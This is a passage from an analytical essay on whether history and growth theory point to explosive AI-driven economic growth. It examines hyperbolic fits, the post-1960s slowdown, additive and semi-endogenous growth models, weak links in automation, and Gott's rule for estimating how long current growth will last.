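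The equation seems to be missing something important. When Roodman fits it to output per person instead of total output, the typical simulated path reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. Since 1960, actual output has also landed lower and lower in the range that the preferred fit predicts.

The predicted date has moved too. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median date for infinity is 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moves it sixteen years later, to 2047. If he stops in 2000 and uses the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates instead, he gets 2022, which has already passed.

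### Doubts about the ancient figures

Hanson and Roodman both rely on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago and how much they produced. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the sources of such estimates. He was testing a claim from a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

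Income figures are no better. Roodman fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. DeLong estimated incomes before 1820 from population growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in DeLong's series rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but part of that pattern may come from how he built the series.

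Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence it had been accelerating hyperbolically for thousands of years before. A single jump in the growth rate around that time fits the evidence at least as well, and the most reliable early data are weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. If there was only one jump and it is over, there is much less historical reason to expect another.

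Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. A growth rate proportional to the size of the economy means *B* = 1, but any *B* above 0 is enough for a singularity. He also pointed out that a jump doesn't rule out further jumps, and that Hanson's modes also lead to a singularity if each new one comes sooner and grows faster. But he accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

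Roodman had also checked whether errors in the old data would change his date. In one test, he multiplied the earliest figures by about 2.7 and later ones by progressively less. In another, he divided by the same factors. The date moved by only three or four years. However, each test shifts all the old figures in the same direction. Growth rates depend on differences between figures, so errors in opposite directions could change the date much more.

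Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in the same discussion that if population estimates for the year 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration between the period before that year and the 1,500 years after it could disappear. He thought the real error could easily be larger. Even so, he preferred a model of continuous acceleration. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and three separate exponentials fit that period terribly. A model with several separate curves also has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

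Christiano is right about the extra parameters, but acceleration since 1500 fits both views. Garfinkel's single jump took centuries, so he would also expect growth to rise during that period. Evidence from before 1500 could distinguish the two views, but the data from then are the worst. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair for growth as a whole, though it overstates the support for any particular curve.

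### A population forecast for November 2026

The 1960 population hyperbola that Thorstad uses as an example has had more time to fail. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to two thousand years of estimates and published it in *Science*. Their formula was:

*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

*N* is world population and *t* is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on 13 November 2026, which makes population infinite in the formula. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, thinks the date, a Friday the thirteenth, was a joke. The fit was serious, and the table compares its results with United Nations mid-year estimates.

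| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 130 | 8.2 |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expected population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slightly.

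The forecast looked good for decades. In 1980, twenty years after publication, the population was larger than the formula predicted, and it fell behind only in the 1990s. But growth was already too slow by 1980, at about 1.8% a year and falling, when the formula required 2.1% and rising. A check of a hyperbola should therefore cover the growth rate as well as the level, and Roodman's curve already does badly on such a check.

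Population growth really had accelerated for centuries, so this failure doesn't show that growth never accelerates. People then began having fewer children as they grew richer, which no one could have predicted from the earlier figures alone. Forecasts that assume steady growth can also miss this kind of change. Someone who projected the growth rate of 1700 forward would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

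### The slowdown since the 1960s

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the recent slowdown deserves much more weight. His *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* notes that actual growth was almost always near the top of the range predicted by Roodman's model between 1600 and 1970, and near the bottom between 1980 and 2019. Random shocks should not produce such long runs. Vinding also notes that most long-range economic projections expect growth to keep declining.

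Elsewhere Vinding makes a more original argument by measuring history in doublings of the world economy instead of years. World growth was around 5% a year in the 1960s and averaged 2.65% from 2015 to 2022, a figure he takes from World Bank data. Growth has fallen by nearly half over three or four doublings, and he calls a decline over that many doublings unprecedented.

Counting doublings of the world economy instead of years makes the slowdown look far more important. The slowdown's sixty years make up half a percent of the time since 10,000 BCE. But in Roodman's data, the economy has grown about 46,000-fold since then, or 15.5 doublings, and about a fifth to a quarter of those came during the slowdown.

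Doublings are also the natural unit for testing a hyperbola, because in that model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. With *B* at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes economic history before the slowdown as a nearly straight line of shrinking doubling times that pointed to infinity in the early twenty-first century. The economy has since departed from that line, whether or not the ancient part of it is accurate.

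Vinding's argument has weaknesses too. Falling population growth accounts for about half of the decline in growth, though growth per person has fallen as well. Starting in the 1960s also makes the decline look steeper, because growth was unusually fast that decade, when Japan and much of Western Europe were catching up with the United States. A slowdown over three doublings in the farming era would have lasted nearly 3,000 years, and Garfinkel's criticisms make it hard to rule one out.

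The slowdown is strong evidence against the idea that growth still follows a smooth hyperbola. It is weaker evidence against a new growth mode, since growth didn't gradually speed up before Hanson's earlier modes began. But Christiano notes that a series of exponentials doesn't predict the slowdown either.

### Growth by constant amounts

Perhaps economists see a slowdown because they expect the wrong kind of growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and hours worked don't explain. Economists usually assume that it grows by a constant percentage, but Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount.

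He sets American productivity in 1947 at 1. Since then it has risen by about 0.0245 each year, so its growth rate has fallen from 2.45% at first to about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when productivity had doubled, and about 0.9% by 2019.

Philippon tests linear and exponential growth by fitting both to productivity data from 1947 to 1983 and using them to predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. Both fit the first period equally well, but in the second, the linear model stays close to actual productivity while the exponential model overshoots badly. He then makes repeated forecasts for 23 countries, using data that start in 1890. The exponential model's ten-year forecasts have errors 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's.

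Incomes can still grow faster than productivity, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. With Philippon's figures and constant hours of work, American output per person would roughly double by 2100 and would then be growing by around 0.7% a year. If it grew by a steady 2% a year instead, it would be 4.3 times today's level by 2100.

After Karnofsky's 8,200 years, the additive model gives incomes a little over 400 times today's, while 2% annual growth multiplies them by 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>. Growth in the additive model wouldn't run out of atoms. The usual definition counts this future as stagnation because the growth rate falls toward zero, but people still get richer every year, and by increasing amounts. A proponent of the reply therefore can't treat it as a dramatic break with the present.

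Later work supports Philippon, with some qualifications. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compare the additive and exponential models by how well each predicts productivity ten years ahead. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones who wrote about recipes.) American data up to 1960 aren't enough to tell which model is better. With data up to 2022, even someone who strongly favoured exponential growth in 1890 should be almost certain of the additive model.

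That certainty applies only to a choice between two models. The three economists say they can't reject something in between, such as weakly accelerating growth. Philippon had found the additive model better in all 23 countries, but they report this only for most countries. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they claim strong evidence for the additive model in the United States and describe the international data as consistent with it. The result also depends on how productivity is measured. When Philippon uses a series that adjusts for workers' education, American productivity growth slows somewhat even compared with a straight line.

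A bigger problem for sceptics is that the yearly gain sometimes jumps. Philippon finds one jump in the American data, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. In older British data on output per person, he finds one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. Callum Jones and his colleagues estimate that the American jump more than tripled the yearly gain. So the additive model makes acceleration unlikely in an ordinary decade, but it doesn't rule out a jump after a major new technology. Even so, tripling a gain of under 1% a year would leave growth far below 30%.

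### What each baseline makes extraordinary

| Baseline | What it predicts for this century | What would be extraordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Steady frontier growth | Income per person in rich countries about 4.3 times as high by 2100 | Explosive growth, or a long stagnation |
| Long acceleration | Explosive growth within decades, unless something stops it | Another century of growth at 2% or 3% |
| Slowdown since the 1960s | Growth below today's rate and still falling | A return to 5%, let alone 30% |
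| Constant yearly gains | American output per person about doubles by 2100 | Steady 2% growth, unless the yearly gain jumps |

Three of the four baselines support the reply's claim that steady growth is not a safe default, but only one of them, the long acceleration, points to an explosion. The other two point to slower growth, so a sceptic can give up the steady baseline and still find an explosion extraordinary.

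The long acceleration is also the least secure of the four. Its early data are poor, and its best-known curves have failed or are diverging from the facts. A more modest version is still defensible, in which growth rates have risen greatly at least once and could do so again. That version makes it unreasonable to treat an explosion as nearly impossible, but it gives no reason to expect one by a particular date.

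Davidson suggests giving recent growth more weight in short forecasts and the long record more weight in distant ones. Based on the two trends alone, he wouldn't confidently predict or rule out explosive growth by 2100. This rule is sensible when nobody knows why growth sped up or later stopped speeding up. A forecaster with a good explanation of both could ask whether the same causes are still at work, instead of choosing a baseline by its length.

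## What growth theory says about steady growth and its alternatives

Economists have an explanation for why growth sped up and later stopped speeding up. It starts from an unusual property of ideas. A computer helps one worker at a time, so a million workers need a million computers. But once someone has written a spreadsheet program, a million workers can all use it. Income per person therefore depends on how many ideas people have found in total, and that depends on how many people have been looking. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds a theory of long-run growth on these two facts. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford University, who also wrote about recipes.)

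### The idea equation

Theories of this kind share an equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>

- *A* is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by how productive it makes the economy. d*A*/d*t* is the amount that research adds to it each year.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace of research.
- λ is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If it is lower, they find less than twice as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
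- φ is how past discoveries affect new ones. Above 0, old ideas help researchers find new ones, as the internet has. Below 0, the easy discoveries have gone and each further gain takes more work.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *g* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ−1</sup>. If the number of researchers stays constant, only *A* can change on the right, and φ corresponds to *r* in Ord's equation. Growth is then steady only when φ is exactly 1, because *A* drops out. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate, and if φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

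For an economy that starts at 2% a year and keeps the same number of researchers, the growth rate after *t* years is

*g* = 2% / [1 + 0.02 × (1 − φ) × *t*]

If φ is −2, then 1 − φ is 3, and after a century the denominator is 1 + 0.02 × 3 × 100 = 7. Growth has fallen to 2%/7, or about 0.3% a year. Productivity is 1.9 times its starting level, compared with 7.4 times if growth had stayed at 2%.

| φ | Growth after 100 years | Growth after 500 years |
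|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 2.5% | infinite at year 500 |
| 1.5 | infinite at year 100 | no value |

Philippon found that productivity rises by the same amount every year. A φ of 0 would produce this pattern if the number of researchers were constant, but that number has multiplied, so his result points to a φ below 0.

Growth can still be steady when φ is below 1, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises at a rate *n*, growth settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ). With φ at −2 and λ at 1, growth of 2% a year requires 6% more researchers every year, or about 400 times as many after a century. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because the research that drives growth is part of the model, but the long-run pace depends on population growth, which comes from outside it.

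Jones and three colleagues estimated φ by comparing productivity growth with research effort. American productivity growth has held steady or declined since the 1930s, while research effort has risen enormously. If λ is 1, these figures imply a φ of about −2. For computer chips φ is about 0.8, because doubling the density of transistors came to require 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. For corn and soybeans it is around −5 or −6. The estimates differ a lot, but φ was below 1 in essentially every case.

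### Where American growth came from

If φ is −2 and the labour force grows by 1% a year, the formula gives long-run growth of only a third of a percent a year. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones explains the difference by breaking that 2% down into its sources.

| Source | Percentage points of growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100% |
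| More schooling | 0.5 | Lives are finite |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Waste can't fall below zero |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100% |
| More people | 0.3 | Lasts only while the population grows |

The first four sources accounted for about 85% of the growth, and none of them can keep rising forever. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but has since levelled off among young Americans. The share of people in work rose from about 55% to 62% as more women took jobs.

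Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. His provisional figure for talent and resources comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. The split between a larger research share and a larger population also depends on his assumption that 1% more researchers eventually raises productivity by a third of a percent. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), Fernald and Jones had found a similar result, 0.38, by dividing productivity growth of 1.61% a year by growth in research of 4.2%. This corresponds to a φ of about −1.6.

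The accounting doesn't give a date for the slowdown. Jones calculates that growth would take 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1% if φ is −2, but about 200 years if φ has the value for computer chips. New researchers could also delay the slowdown. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, points to China and India, and to women, who made up only 12% of American inventors in 2020.

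### When the population shrinks

Population growth, the one source of economic growth that could last, is also slowing. Women in rich countries have about 1.7 children on average, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asks what would happen if fertility fell to that level worldwide.

A constant population would keep finding ideas, so living standards would rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If the population shrank, living standards would approach a ceiling. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, all future research would add up to only 100 years at today's level. If productivity were growing by 1% a year at the start, living standards would then level off at 60% to 90% above today's. Even with φ at 1, they would level off at 2.7 times today's level.

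This kind of stagnation follows from people having fewer children, even without a catastrophe or a shortage of atoms. Productivity would be halfway to its ceiling in about a century, so for a forecast of the next hundred years, this is a much better reason to doubt steady growth than the size of the galaxy.

### What a knife-edge proves

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that steady growth is suspicious because it needs φ to be exactly 1, or some other parameter to take an exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. How fast easy discoveries run out depends on what there is to discover, and how much old ideas help depends on how well researchers can use them. Davidson sees no reason for these two effects to cancel exactly.

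Other models of steady growth have the same problem. In one from 1962, doubling the machinery per worker has to make each worker exactly twice as productive. In another, from 1988, someone who knows twice as much has to learn exactly twice as fast. The economist Robert Solow said one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect such luck with the first kind of model. Davidson also cites a proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs such a condition.

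Jones's own model requires the population to grow at a constant rate. He defends this as more natural than the other conditions because living things multiply in proportion to their number, as when one cell becomes two, then four. But people can decide to have fewer children, and the United Nations expects population growth to end this century.

A knife-edge condition in a model doesn't make steady growth improbable. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of Davidson's report, Korinek points out that any theory with predictive power imposes exact restrictions on the world, and that Newton's physics has many of them. He judges a restriction by whether it is plausible and fits the evidence.

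The knife-edge condition is also less strict over one century than over ten thousand years. With a constant number of researchers, any φ between about 0.83 and 1.1 would keep growth between 1.5% and 2.5% for a hundred years, which most people would call steady. The better evidence against steady growth is that the national estimate of φ is far below this range while the supply of new researchers is slowing.

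More than a century of stable growth also gives sceptics reason to suspect that some mechanism holds it stable. But in Jones's accounting, several unrelated sources happened to add up to about 2% a year, and Korinek allows that separate processes could have produced steady growth by chance.

In 2020, the economist Pietro Peretto proposed a model of steady growth. Research in the model would make growth accelerate, but high profits attract new firms, which spread the research over more products. Firms enter at just the rate that keeps growth constant, so no parameter has to happen to have the right value. Davidson finds some of the model's implications hard to believe, such as that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Jones suggests more loosely that a major new technology every few decades may have kept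 the 2% trend going, and that AI could be the latest in the series.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that semi-endogenous models explain recent growth, but he still gives about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100. His estimates seem a fair reading of the evidence, and 20% is too high for proponents of an intelligence explosion to treat steady growth as nearly impossible. A stabilising mechanism would also make an explosion less likely, since whatever kept growth from speeding up when electricity and computers arrived might do the same with AI.

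### How AI could restore the lost feedback

Semi-endogenous models can also produce accelerating growth. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who found more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson reports some evidence for this from Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from each other since the last ice age. Their order by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions is a very small sample, but such a match would happen by chance only once in 120 times.

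The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output could still pay for more machines and better schools, but it no longer led to more people looking for ideas. On this account, growth stopped accelerating because families became smaller, and nothing about ideas themselves prevents it from accelerating again.

AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of researchers and other workers and people can use output to build more AI. More ideas would then raise output, people could use that output to build more AI researchers, and those researchers would find more ideas. Growth accelerates if doubling everything that output can buy eventually more than doubles output, even as ideas get harder to find.

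Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this happens. Let output be *A* × *K*<sup>β</sup>, where *K* is all capital, including the AI systems that replace workers, and β says how much output rises when capital does. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if

β + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the second term is one third. If β is 1, so that twice as many factories and AI workers produce twice as much output, then doubling capital and research together eventually multiplies output by 2<sup>4/3</sup>, or about 2.5. Land and other inputs that output can't buy would lower β. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would still accelerate with β as low as 0.68.

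They also show that growth could be explosive without accelerating and without any new technology after the AI itself. They estimate that at 2023 hardware prices, enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. If an AI at that price could replace an average American worker, the economy could grow by more than 30% a year by investing a fifth of its output in new machines and AI workers. This simple version ignores wear and tear, which is a serious omission because the $15,000 estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, and replacing a third of the AI workforce every year would use up much of the investment.

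Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and take regulation especially seriously, though they think it would need lasting cooperation between countries. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. They don't think high confidence is justified, because the forecast applies the models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

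Davidson is more cautious, and in his main text he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He gets this by combining a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does. In an appendix, he puts the overall probability at about 30%. Growth theory supports only the estimate that explosive growth would follow, since it can't predict when such AI will arrive.

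Korinek warned Davidson that gross world product might not reflect an AI explosion at all. He imagines humans and AIs living on separate islands. The AIs' technology doubles every year, and they trade some services to the humans for energy. The humans enjoy the services but have to pay more and more for their own energy, so their measured output rises only modestly. Korinek counts a scenario like this among his central expectations. If he is right, slow economic growth would be poor evidence that machine intelligence was advancing slowly.

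### Whether 30% must be harder than 3%

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects to both reports. He argues that keeping a rich economy growing at 3% a year is already extremely hard, so rates far above that should seem even less plausible. A proponent who replies to doubts about an explosion by stressing how hard it is to sustain present growth therefore seems to give another reason to doubt one.

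The answer depends on what makes 3% growth hard to sustain. In the idea equation, research needs ever more researchers, and the human population can't supply them. AI that replaces researchers would remove that shortage. Ideas would be as hard to find as before, but if factories could supply 30% more AI researchers every year, productivity growth would settle at 10% a year with φ still at −2. Davidson accepts that in one sense this amounts to saying "this time is different", but it is also a return to the older pattern, in which output could increase the number of workers.

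Hammond also applies the knife-edge criticism to the explosive models. In the simplest of them, output rises in exact proportion to capital, and the result changes completely if the relationship is even slightly different. This criticism fails against Erdil and Besiroglu, because their condition for acceleration holds over a wide range of values. The value only has to be high enough, whereas steady growth requires an exact one.

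His doubts about whether research would stay productive are harder to answer. He expects the return to extra research to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough, and thinks gains in one industry may not add up to gains for the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria may keep finding cheaper ways to make pizza, but people eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help with those. The estimates of φ come from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed what happens when it grows by 30%.

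Hammond doubts explosive growth in GDP but expects an intelligence explosion. He thinks it will speed up science and give the economy a temporary, possibly dramatic boost, but he struggles to imagine 30% growth lasting. So a person can accept much of the case against explosive economic growth and still reject Thorstad's conclusion about machines.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Economists have recently argued mostly about what happens when AI can do many tasks but not all of them. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. But he expects "weak links", tasks that are essential and hard to improve, to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices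 almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the working paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

When the steps of a project must follow one another, almost all of the gain from automation comes from the last few tasks. If machines do half of the work instantly, the project takes half as long, so the same people can finish only twice as many projects in the same time. If machines do 90% of the work, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold.

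Weak links limit how far output can rise, but the growth rate also depends on how fast automation happens. In this example, output would grow by about 8% a year if machines went from doing none of the work to doing 90% of it over 30 years, and by 33% a year if they did so in eight. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise argue that incomplete automation can produce explosive growth for a while if it comes quickly enough.

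Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure these effects from American data. They find that automation has helped mainly by replacing people, who improve slowly, with machines that improve quickly. On single tasks, machines' productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to a summary of their talk (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). The numbers are still preliminary. An earlier abstract (Marginal Revolution, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026) gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different comparison.

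Their forecasts vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a result in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion perhaps becomes detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, which assumes everything improves as fast as computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

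Both sides of that dispute accept that growth could accelerate, but they disagree about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. Past automation is a limited guide to this because it has never taken over every essential task. Steam engines, tractors and computers all left essential work that only people could do.

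## Turning a distant limit into a probability for this century

At 2% growth a year, the limit is about 8,200 years away, so the fact that present growth must end does not by itself show that almost anything could happen this century. People who use the reply often infer this anyway. In Cold Takes' *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky describes a common reaction to his essay: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?"

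Karnofsky answers partly by trying to look at history as someone billions of years old would. From that point of view, growth of a few percent a year has only just begun. In *This Can't Go On*, he compares people today to passengers on a plane that is speeding down a runway and will soon run out of room. On his figures, though, the runway ahead is about 40 times as long as the part already covered.

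A forecaster needs two more numbers to get a probability for the next hundred years. One is the chance that growth at today's rate ends within that time. The other is the chance that, if it does end, growth speeds up rather than slowing down or collapsing.

### Three assumptions about the end date

Suppose growth of a few percent a year has lasted 200 years and can last at most another 8,200. The simplest assumption is that growth is equally likely to end in any of those 8,200 years. The chance that it ends in the next hundred is then 100/8,200, or about 1.2%.

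The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last, using only how long it has lasted so far. For growth that is 200 years old, his rule gives a chance of 100/(200 + 100), or 33%, that it will end within the next 100 years.

Other forecasters may have no idea whether growth will end in decades, centuries or millennia. They could use a logarithmic spread, in which an end between 10 and 100 years from now is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. If the earliest possible end is 10 years away and the latest is 8,200, the chance for the next century is

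log(100/10) / log(8,200/10) = 1/2.91, or 34%

The table multiplies each of these chances by the share of endings that are accelerations, which it sets at 10% and then at 50%.

| Assumption about the end date | Growth at today's rate ends within 100 years | It ends in an acceleration (10% share) | It ends in an acceleration (50% share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Gott's rule | 33% | 3.3% | 17% |
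| Logarithmic spread | 34% | 3.4% | 17% |

The highest result is about 140 times the lowest. The assumption about the end date accounts for a factor of 28, and the share of accelerations for a factor of 5.

The physical limit matters much less, except with an even spread. Gott's rule doesn't use the limit, and gives growth a 2.4% chance of lasting more than another 8,200 years. Ruling that out because of the limit raises the chance that growth ends within a century from 33.3% to 34.1%. With the logarithmic spread, moving the limit ten times further away lowers the chance from 34% to 26%. The earliest possible date for the end of growth, which is just a guess, makes a bigger difference. Setting it at 1 year instead of 10 raises the chance from 34% to 51%, and setting it at 50 years lowers it to 14%.

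### Why an even spread is not neutral

An even spread implies great confidence in steady growth, though it may look like the natural choice for someone who knows only the limit. It gives an 88% chance that 2% growth lasts at least another 1,000 years, which would make the economy about 400 million times its present size. It also gives a 50% chance that growth lasts at least another 4,100 years and makes the economy 10<sup>35</sup> times as large. A sceptic who rejects an intelligence explosion as too extraordinary can hardly start from an assumption that makes such growth likely.

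The limit on atoms gives only the latest date by which 2% growth must end. A shortage of researchers, energy or good ideas could end it much sooner, so 1.2% is probably far too low a probability for this century. A higher probability helps the proponent less than it might seem, because all of those shortages would slow growth rather than speed it up.

### Gott's rule

Gott (1993) bases his rule on the Copernican principle, the idea that observers should not assume they are in a special place. Few places are special, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. Gott applies this to time, reasoning that someone who comes across a thing at an ordinary moment is equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime.

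He first used the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its lifetime. When that middle half begins, a quarter of the lifetime has passed, so the future is three times as long as the past. When it ends, the future is a third as long as the past. He therefore told a friend that there was a 50% chance the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves retells the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, his first critique of the rule.

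The rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + *Y*) that something lasts at least another *Y* times its present age. Another 100 years is half the present age of modern growth, so *Y* is 0.5 and the chance that growth lasts that long is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. The chance that it ends sooner is the remaining third, shown as 33% in the table.

The rule has done well in some tests. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) checks predictions that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age, which should be right 95% of the time. He made these predictions for 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 article appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted range. For 313 world leaders in power on the same day, the predictions were right in 295 cases, wrong in 17 and undecided in one.

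Caves thinks such tests miss the point because they use large groups that mix old and new things. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott refused. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, reports that all six had died.

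Gott answers that the rule works for a dog chosen at random, but that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. That is a fair defence of his statistics, but economic growth is a single thing of known age, and Caves shows that applying the rule to such a case requires a further assumption.

Let *S*(*T*) be the probability, before anyone knows its age, that a period of growth lasts at least *T* years in total. Once someone learns that it has already lasted 200 years, the chance that it lasts another 100 is *S*(300)/*S*(200). The result depends entirely on the shape of *S*:

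- If *S*(*T*) is proportional to 1/*T*, the chance of surviving the century is 200/300, as in Gott's rule.
- If every total length up to 8,400 years is equally likely, the chance is 8,100/8,200, which brings back the 1.2% chance of an end.
- If growth has a constant 0.1% chance of ending each year, its age makes no difference, and the chance of an end within a century is 9.5%.

Observing growth at an ordinary moment doesn't help determine which of these is right. *How to Select Observers* (2020) similarly objects that Gott jumps to a probability without stating a prior.

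The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, found another problem. If two plays are running and one is older, they have been running together for exactly as long as the newer one has been running. The rule therefore gives the same probability to "the newer play is still running next year" and "both plays are still running next year". Those probabilities can be equal only if the older play is certain to be running whenever the newer one is, which is absurd. Some readers replied that a pair of plays needs a different prior from a single play. This may rescue the rule for single plays, but it also supports Caves's view that the prior determines the answer.

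Economic growth has the same problem, because people can define the current growth regime in several ways. According to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the world economy has grown faster than 2% a year only in the last hundred years. Under Gott's rule, a regime of that age has a 50% chance of ending within a century. If the regime is instead any growth since farming began about 10,000 years ago, the chance is 1%.

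The probability also depends on whether we treat an observer as a random person or as someone at a random point in time. The abstract of Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* assumes a random intelligent observer, but his calculation treats every year alike. Many more people are alive now than in 1820. People have lived a total of roughly 600 billion years since then, and they will live about another trillion in the next century if United Nations projections are right. Counting years of human life instead of calendar years raises the chance of an end within the century from 33% to more than 60%.

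Still, the rule has some good defenders. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, called the argument self-refuting, but in a note added in 2005 Monton said he now thought it mostly right. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, one that has been shooting for minutes and another for years. Seeing the older one stop just then would be much more surprising. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) finds Gott's arguments flawed but considers one of his conclusions plausible, and equivalent to a much older rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. After *N* successes in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a chance of success of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied year by year to 200 years of growth, it also gives a 33% chance of growth ending within a century.

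Both sides agree that better information should replace Gott's rule. Gott says he wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see its beginning. Similarly, someone who asks about the end of steady growth because AI is advancing quickly isn't observing at a random moment. Caves would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scales, and growth has several. World population may peak in the 2080s, and on Charles Jones's figures growth could take anywhere from 14 to 200 years to fall halfway to its long-run rate. These time scales make a change within the century fairly likely, perhaps more likely than Gott's rule does, but they point to slower growth.

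### How many endings would be accelerations

The atom calculation doesn't show what share of endings to steady growth are accelerations. A proponent might choose 50% or more, because in Hanson's history foraging and farming both gave way to faster growth. A sceptic might choose 10%, because growth has been slowing since the 1960s and population growth is expected to stop.

Collapse also accounts for some of the probability. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, considers a collapse of society inevitable, though he thinks it could make way for new growth and a very different kind of economy. One can doubt that collapse is inevitable and still count it as a possibility alongside fading growth and an explosion.

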